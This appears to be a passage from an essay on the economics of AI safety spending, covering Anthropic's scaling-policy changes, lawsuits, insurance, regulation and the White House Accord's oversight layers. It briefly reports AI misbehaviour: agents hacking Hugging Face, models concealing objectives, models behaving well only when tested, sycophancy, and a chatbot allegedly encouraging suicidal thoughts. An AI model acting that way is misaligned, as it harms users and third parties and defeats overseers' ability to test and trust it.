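Research papers are easier to count. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "alignment" and "testing", then used an OpenAI model to discard papers that weren't really about safety or reliability. This left 1,178 papers, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities, and the model assigned each to one of eight topics.

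With credit for joint papers divided between institutions, safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%). The companies increasingly concentrated this work on alignment and testing, and published little on what happens once people use a model.

Strauss and colleagues argue that business incentives increasingly shape this research, but they also attribute the emphasis on the model itself to researchers' concern about existential risk. We can't separate the two influences using their topic categories, because the alignment category covers making a model "functional, helpful, and harmless" as well as deception and power-seeking. A paper on getting a chatbot to follow instructions counts the same as one on catching a model that hides its goals, although the first is much more likely to help a developer release a product.

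The researchers' keyword counts for narrower subjects are more informative. The table shows some of them as papers per 1,000 generative AI papers from each group. Not all of the papers counted are about safety.

| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, coding errors and factual mistakes | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Sycophancy, persuasion, addictiveness and reward hacking | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Finance | 5.9 | 10.1 |
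| Medicine | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5.2 | 14.8 |

Companies wrote twice as often as universities about mistakes that annoy customers, but only a third as often about misinformation, which mostly harms other people. This fits the view that the market supplies the kinds of alignment that customers notice. The evidence is thin, because the companies' rates are based on only 24 papers for the first subject and 8 for the second. Companies may also avoid publishing how they catch spammers so that spammers don't learn from it.

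Publications are a poor measure of spending. Google DeepMind published far less in 2024 than in 2023, possibly because it was keeping more research from competitors. A company that published its safety research but hid its product research would seem to focus more on safety than it did. But the study missed some public safety work, because it excluded system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model.

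### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic also made a potentially expensive commitment in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set safety levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. If Anthropic became able to build such models before it could provide the safeguards, it would pause training or delay deployment until it caught up. The commitment applied whether or not rivals did the same.

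Such a promise has an expected cost even if the company never has to pause. Suppose there was a one-in-five chance each year of a 180-day pause, and the company lost $12.8 million in added profit each day it paused, as in the earlier example. The expected cost would be about $460 million a year, not counting customers who left for good. The promise may also have helped Anthropic recruit researchers and win customers' trust, which would have lowered the net cost.

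Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, removed the unilateral commitment. Anthropic separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put many of the strictest safeguards in the second group. It promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. It would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

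Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had not introduced the rules it had hoped its policy would encourage. A company acting alone probably could not provide some of the safeguards for the most capable models, such as protection from theft by the best-equipped states. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

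The difficulty of testing would be a problem even for a company with no rivals, although it could equally be a reason for more caution. Kaplan's point is much closer to the opportunity-cost argument, but it can be read in two ways. A company may refuse to stop because stopping would cost it too much or because it believes stopping would do no good, and either reason leads to the same policy. The second reason has some support in Gan's model, where a company that slows down alone leaves most of the risk in place.

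The remaining promise resembles the "pacing" strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leader waits for its rival. But Anthropic itself decides whether it is the leader and how high the risk is. When several companies have similar models, each can sincerely believe that another is ahead.

### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic's earlier policy was also conditional. From October 2024, a note in it allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind included similar provisions in their policies in 2025.

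| | When the developer could relax its safeguards | Conditions it set itself |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar measures | No comparable list |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |

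OpenAI's clause was the most restrictive of the three because it let the company lower its safeguards towards a careless rival's level, but not all the way to it. Google DeepMind's was the loosest. The company reasoned that some measures protect society only if every relevant developer takes them, so whether it adopted them might depend on what others did.

That reasoning works better for misuse than for misalignment. If criminals can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, a developer's filter on its own model prevents little harm, so *H* in the decision rule falls. But a model that might act destructively on its own adds to the danger, however many other dangerous models exist. A rival's carelessness doesn't reduce that added danger, but it does make caution more damaging to the developer's market position, which is the pressure the opportunity-cost argument describes.

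The clauses could also lead developers to relax their safeguards one after another. If one developer releases a model without safeguards, a second may relax its own, and a third can then cite both. OpenAI's lower limit slows this process but may not stop it, because the general standard could fall even if each company stayed slightly more protective than the one before.

The existence of a clause doesn't show that a company has used it. Showing that competition lowered a safeguard would require an announcement under the clause, or internal records that the company had a stricter safeguard ready and dropped it after a rival's launch.

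### What Anthropic told its investors

In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic had to describe the conflict between its mission and profit to prospective investors. It told them that it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This allows the company to give up profit for safety but doesn't require it to put the mission first.

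Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares because of this status. Even if some did, the shares opened 34% above their offer price.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to protect the company's mission, and its five trustees have no financial stake in the company's performance. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold 50.1% of those votes. The trust helps nominate the seventh, who also needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees cannot direct everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board.

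The founders' votes matter more to the opportunity-cost argument than the trust. Outside shareholders who wanted Anthropic to spend less on alignment could not outvote the founders, and the trustees would struggle to make the founders spend more. The decision rests largely with the founders, who have both a stated commitment to safety and a very large financial interest in the company.

Anthropic's spending plans add to the pressure. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company can meet them only if it keeps growing fast. He also reads the prospectus to mean that the business depends on AI that improves itself, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

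Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's models write much of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the research meant to detect the problem. Models have also become better at concealing their objectives, which may make alignment harder to measure. Anthropic added that no insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the worst incidents. This supports the earlier point that a developer's share of the harm, *s*, falls once the damage exceeds what it can pay.

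Bhaskar Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that the filing presents all these dangers only as possible costs to the company. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harm to everyone else. In the decision rule's terms, a prospectus covers *sH*, and he wants the company to publish the rest of *H*. Securities law requires a company to disclose *sH*, so leaving out the rest is little evidence of Anthropic's priorities, but investors therefore price only the harm that might reach them.

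### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. The statement concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

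The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, noted that they rarely agree about AI. Max Tegmark, whose institute campaigns for more caution, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Such a range makes it hard to dismiss the statement as the work of one faction. But people with such different aims can't all want Anthropic to spend more on alignment, and the statement doesn't mention the company's budget.

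The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) criticises the gap between the company's safety branding and its conduct. According to Constantin, the charges include that Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitments in February and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The first charge is correct, but the statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is harder to defend, since the company published the new policy with its reasons. The lobbying charge is more disputed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a leaked draft bill from the company as stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts that it would be better than no bill, because it would override so much state law.

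Anthropic defends carrying on by arguing that a slowdown works only if others join. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that in June, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also says in its prospectus that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but won't slow down alone.

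Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and another signatory, thinks this is too little to expect of the company. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written as So8res (2026), he leaves open whether it can be right for a developer to build a dangerous technology because it would do so more safely than its competitors. But he argues that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. A company could fail this demanding standard even if it spent more on alignment than any of its rivals.

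Anthropic has accepted some costs that a company interested only in profit would probably have avoided. Amodei said in February that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to sell to firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. It also kept its terms in the dispute with the Pentagon. Neither decision was about alignment, but both show that Anthropic's leaders can turn down money, which makes it harder to blame every weakened promise on commercial necessity.

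### Why a small budget isn't proof

Nobody knows how much alignment spending would be enough. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other prominent researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethics, but they based that figure on a judgement about priorities, not a calculation of costs and benefits. The right share also depends on how fast companies are developing AI, since in Gan's model the risk stays high if they keep racing, even when a much larger share goes to safety.

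Self-interest alone could justify a large alignment budget. At Anthropic's May valuation, a catastrophe that wiped out the company would have cost its shareholders $965 billion, so cutting that probability by a tenth of a percentage point would have been worth almost $1 billion to them. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%, so there is plenty of risk to reduce. If a company with that view won't spend half that amount on such work, it must doubt that the work would reduce the risk that much, or expect to lose more by falling behind competitors.

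Alignment budgets are harder to judge because RLHF improves both the product and its alignment, so a company could truthfully report very different shares depending on how it classifies that work. If a developer spends $10 billion on research, including $200 million on work that only serves safety and $2 billion on training that serves both, its alignment share is 2% without the training and 22% with it. The 2% figure better reflects what the developer does without being paid by customers, but the 22% figure may better reflect how well its models behave.

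A shortage of people or ideas could also keep spending low. Stephen McAleese, a writer on LessWrong, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety worldwide. Paying each of them $1 million a year would cost $600 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Money is clearly not what limits Anthropic's spending, since Mowshowitz reports that the company had $131 billion on hand. But the shortage is becoming a weaker explanation. If models now do a growing share of safety research, a developer can get more research done by buying computing power, and how it divides its chips becomes a better test of its priorities than how many researchers it employs.

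Internal records could help separate these explanations. The most useful would be a list of alignment projects that staff proposed and managers refused, with the reasons and where the chips or people went instead. If the refused projects were ready to start and the resources went to a product launch, commercial pressure would be the likely cause. If managers approved nearly everything but jobs stayed vacant despite high salaries, the limit would be a shortage of qualified people. Idle chips in the alignment team's allocation would point to a lack of ideas.

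Researchers could also compare how long a developer tests similar models when a rival is about to launch and when none is. A sharp fall in testing before a rival's launch would be evidence of commercial pressure, because a shortage of talent wouldn't suddenly get worse just then. The evidence would be stronger if the developer first cut checks for faults that customers can't see.

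## How laws, lawsuits and agreements change the incentive

Policy can change the decision rule by making developers bear more of the harm their models cause, which raises *s*, or by imposing the same cost on every developer, so that a careful one loses fewer customers. In the opening example, a developer turned down a project that would gain it $180 million and cost it $200 million, including $150 million for delay. Suppose $50 million of that delay cost is profit lost to rivals who don't wait. If a law makes every developer do the same work, the project costs only $150 million and the developer comes out $30 million ahead. But the law also removes the advantage of looking safer than rivals, so the developer would still lose money if more than $30 million of its gain had come from that advantage.

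### Lawsuits over chatbot harms

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o ahead of Google. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. By October 2026, the company faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

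On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The suit, which also names Sam Altman, accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to children while suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Florida law can make executives personally liable for deception they directed or knowingly allowed (theinnovationattorney, *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*). Eight more states sued on 14 October under consumer protection law, and they also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance (Stanciuc, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, 2026).

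Companies made some of their changes before these suits and some after.

| Change | Date | Nearest lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT starts reminding users to take breaks | 4 August 2025 | Three weeks before the Raine suit |
| OpenAI launches GPT-5, trained to be less sycophantic | 7 August 2025 | Nearly three weeks before the Raine suit |
| OpenAI adds parental controls | Announced 26 August 2025, launched 29 September | Announced on the day the Raines sued |
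| Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, bars under-18s from open-ended chats | November 2025 | 13 months after the first family sued it |
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Two months after Florida's suit and two months before the eight states' |

The parental controls look most like a response to a lawsuit, although OpenAI may already have been working on them. AI companies also faced pressure from government at the time. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies about chatbots and children, and in October California adopted a law on companion chatbots.

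Character.AI gave up the most by banning under-18s, who it said made up less than 10% of its users. Few companies would willingly turn away even that many. It announced the ban a day after senators proposed outlawing such chatbots for minors, so lawsuits were again only part of the reason. In January 2026 it agreed to settle lawsuits brought by several families.

These changes all concern harm that a court can trace, so liability raises *s* mainly for the harms that are easiest to document. A family can produce the saved conversation and argue about what the chatbot wrote, but nobody keeps such a record of a friendship that ended because a chatbot told one friend that they were right.

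States are also trying to apply the law to misbehaving agents. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general (2026) wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. The Iowa Attorney General's Office said the coalition wanted OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the hack until it could run them in a controlled way. OpenAI announced its first training pause two weeks after the letter, but the breach was also a reason to pause, so the letter's influence is hard to judge.

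A large settlement can influence a company's decisions. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' addiction to social media. That is about 9% of Meta's 2025 revenue. But such payments are uncertain and come years after the harm, which weakens the incentive. A developer that sees a 20% chance of paying $5 billion in five years, and discounts future costs at 10% a year, should spend no more than about $620 million today to remove the risk.

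Lawsuits can also discourage companies from testing their models and making public promises about safety. Internal tests can produce warnings that a court later finds, and a company that makes promises can be accused of breaking them. Rules that require testing and publication reduce both problems.

Some of the states' demands would bind only OpenAI, so its rivals would gain from its caution. The states want courts to restrict OpenAI's work on self-improving models unless it can demonstrate that those models are aligned, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A company that has to pay for the harms it causes has a commercial reason to want the same rules to apply to its competitors. OpenAI responded by calling for policies that cover "the entire AI industry — not just one company", and Meta urged its competitors to match the safety measures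 in its settlement.

From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new product liability law that will make some claims easier. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. The law doesn't cover purely financial losses.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance could turn the risk of a rare, enormous payment into a yearly bill that depends on how careful a company is. If an insurer expects $2 million a year in claims from a careless company and $500,000 from a careful one, the careful company should pay about $1.5 million a year less. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) cites commercial property, where rising premiums led owners to install new roofs and make other improvements.

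So far, many insurers have preferred to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, giving them a reason to worry about AI in general. But an exclusion that covers every model equally doesn't encourage them to choose the best-aligned one.

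Developers have trouble finding enough insurance themselves. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed that year to pay authors in a copyright case. Anthropic has warned investors that the worst incidents, which would cause far larger losses, may be uninsurable.

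A few specialists do price AI risk. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in 2025, tests AI agents against its own safety standard and offers cover of up to $50 million for those that pass. This kind of insurance is closer to the incentive that Tomei and colleagues want, because a developer can earn better terms by fixing faults. They also say that a larger market is hard to build because insurers struggle to assess models whose workings nobody fully understands, and because thousands of customers may rely on the same model. One fault could lead them all to claim at once, whereas house fires are mostly independent of each other.

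### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are the best-known examples of common rules for the developers of the most capable models.

| | EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 |
| Main threshold | 10²⁵ calculations in training | 10²⁶ calculations in training, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
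| Main duties | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect models from theft and report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models and critical incidents, and protect whistleblowers |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Government approval before release | Not required | Not required |

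The EU's code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act.

The fines differ greatly in size. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. California's maximum fine is $1 million, and Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

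There appears to be no official estimate of what either set of duties costs a leading developer. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the cost at €6,000–7,000 for a typical high-risk AI system worth €170,000, but that figure covered products such as recruitment software and predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The closest independent estimate concerns New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53. Will Rinehart, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, asked several language models how long a company would need to comply with it, and their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to about $560,000.

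Language models' guesses are weak evidence, and the real figure could easily be ten times higher. Even then, it would be less than half the $12.8 million that one day of delay cost in the earlier example. How much a safety rule costs therefore depends mostly on whether it delays the product.

No study seems to have measured either law's effect on release dates, but one launch suggests the effect was small at first. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States on the same day in August 2025, five days after the EU duties began. Europeans have waited longer for some other AI products, but often because of privacy law. Google's Bard chatbot, for example, reached the EU almost four months after its American launch in 2023.

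The effect on safety work is also unclear. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and most of the measures were voluntary. Companies may have been preparing for the law, or legislators may have written companies' existing practices into it.

SB 53 holds each developer to its own framework, so a vague or modest framework is easier to follow. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that its framework did not require them for models that, like this one, could not act on their own for long periods. The law also lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the change with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore drop its unilateral promise to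 pause without breaking SB 53.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic supported transparency laws such as SB 53 when nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. He now proposes stronger rules, under which qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain size for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for its ability to automate AI research. The government could block a model that failed, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft.

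This would cost developers more than publishing documents does, because they would have to wait for the results before releasing a model. Amodei himself complains that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. A small fraction of that delay would make most AI models obsolete. But if every developer had to wait, careful developers would lose fewer customers.

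### Why insiders say they cannot slow down alone

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns that AI may soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow this progress deliberately. More than 1,200 people eventually signed, including Amodei, Jan Leike and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

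The letter attributes the difficulty to "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Both statements come from people who work inside the companies, and they describe the same problem as the opportunity-cost argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

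Signing required little, though, because the signatories asked for the option to slow down later without committing to do so now. The letter also gives companies an excuse to carry on. Three weeks later, OpenAI's first pause showed that a company can stop briefly on its own. The signatories' claim is more plausible for a slowdown of many months, which no leading developer has tried alone.

The letter also covers countries, which makes the problem harder. Even if a US law bound every American developer, they could still worry about China, whose open-weight models Axios describes as closing the gap. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the letter but wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

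### Whether common rules protect the leaders

Some critics suspect that leading companies want regulation because it would hold back their competitors. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter asking the US government to regulate the pace of AI development, describes critics who saw the letter as an attempt to change the rules of the race. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued against the letter on the day it appeared, saying that centralised control was the greater danger.

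The suspicion has some support from other industries. After the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15%. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that the market for those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining share. Large companies can also spread the cost of compliance over more sales. A $10 million annual compliance bill would cost Anthropic about 0.015% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, but would cost a company with $100 million in sales 10%.

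Thresholds like those in SB 53 can spare small companies most of the expense. They offer less protection from a limit on the speed of AI development, which could prevent anyone from catching up with the leaders, depending on its design. A limit on everyone's computing power would protect the leaders, but smaller developers could close the gap if the limit applied only to the most capable models.

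Who writes the rules also matters. At the G7 meeting in June 2026, AI executives proposed a common framework in which companies and governments would share responsibility for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer if governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. These conditions would make it harder for the largest companies to write standards that only they can meet.

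### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is the broadest agreement among American developers. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

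- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met administration officials on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed.

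| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that each company can define the scope and scale of its own oversight.

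The Accord therefore does little to equalise costs. A company that chooses a thorough auditor pays more and waits longer than one that chooses a lenient auditor, though both comply. The Accord also sets no limit on speed, which is why audits leave the race unchanged in Gan's model. Microsoft, Amazon and all foreign developers are outside the Accord.

The Accord could still matter in court, because a state can accuse a company of deceiving customers if it publicly promises controls and audits but doesn't carry them out. The Accord also raises the possibility of turning its measures into law later, which a government could do more easily once companies have teams and auditors in place.

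### Making safety visible to buyers

Tomei and colleagues propose using the market as well as regulation. Developers would disclose standard information about how they build and test their models. Using this information, insurers would set premiums, auditors would check the claims, large customers would write safety requirements into their contracts, and investors would examine the risks before buying shares.

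Their formula for how a buyer values a risky investment is

*E* − *λσ*

where

- *E* is the expected return;
- *σ* is how widely the return might vary;
- *λ* is how much the buyer dislikes that uncertainty.

Suppose *λ* is 0.5 and a company is choosing between two AI agents. The first has an expected return of $1 million and a *σ* of $600,000, so it is worth $700,000 to the company. The second is less capable but more reliable, with an expected return of $900,000 and a *σ* of $200,000, so it is worth $800,000. Without reliable information, the company might assume that *σ* is $400,000 for both. It would then value the first agent at $800,000 and the second at $700,000, and buy the first even though it is worth less. Disclosure would let the developer of the second agent charge for its reliability, which would raise *G*.

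Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that *E* leaves out harm to people other than the buyer unless someone makes the buyer pay for it, so disclosure alone does little for those people. Large customers may also ask for less safety, as the Pentagon did when it objected to Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude.

The Accord depends on honest audits, and auditors have a reason to please whoever pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 473 polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Some factories hired their own auditors as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Under the Accord, AI companies choose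 their own auditors, as the first group of factories did.

### What mandatory safety did for cars

Carmakers once faced a similar choice. General Motors offered airbags on some of its large cars from 1974 to 1976 and sold only about 10,000, far fewer than it had planned. Dealers were unenthusiastic, but the episode suggests that even a feature that protects the buyer can sell badly when it is expensive and unfamiliar.

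The US government began setting safety standards for cars in the late 1960s. It phased in a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts starting with the 1987 models, and required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 models. The insurer State Farm, which had to pay for injuries, helped bring this about by winning a Supreme Court case in 1983 against the government's attempt to drop an earlier version of the rule. Once every manufacturer had to fit the equipment, none could undercut the others by leaving it out, and each could gain by making it more cheaply.

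The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that its safety standards added $839 to the cost of an average 2001 car, about 4% of the total. It also estimated that vehicle safety technology saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. Not all of these gains came from the standards, because the death rate had been falling for decades before 1966, roads and medical care improved, and manufacturers introduced some of the technology voluntarily.

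Crash-test ratings then gave manufacturers a reason to go beyond the legal minimum. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found that drivers of cars rated "good" in one of its frontal tests were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". Buyers could see the rating before they paid. Tomei and colleagues hope disclosure and auditing can do for AI what these ratings did for cars.

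American car safety measures protected people inside the car better than people outside it. Pedestrian deaths rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022, partly because vehicles became larger, and US standards did little to make vehicles less dangerous to pedestrians. An AI safety regime built around what customers want could also fail to protect third parties.

Car regulators also have tens of thousands of fatal crashes a year to learn from, while an AI catastrophe might happen only once. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models, unlike cars in a crash test, increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model could earn a good rating by behaving well only during the test.
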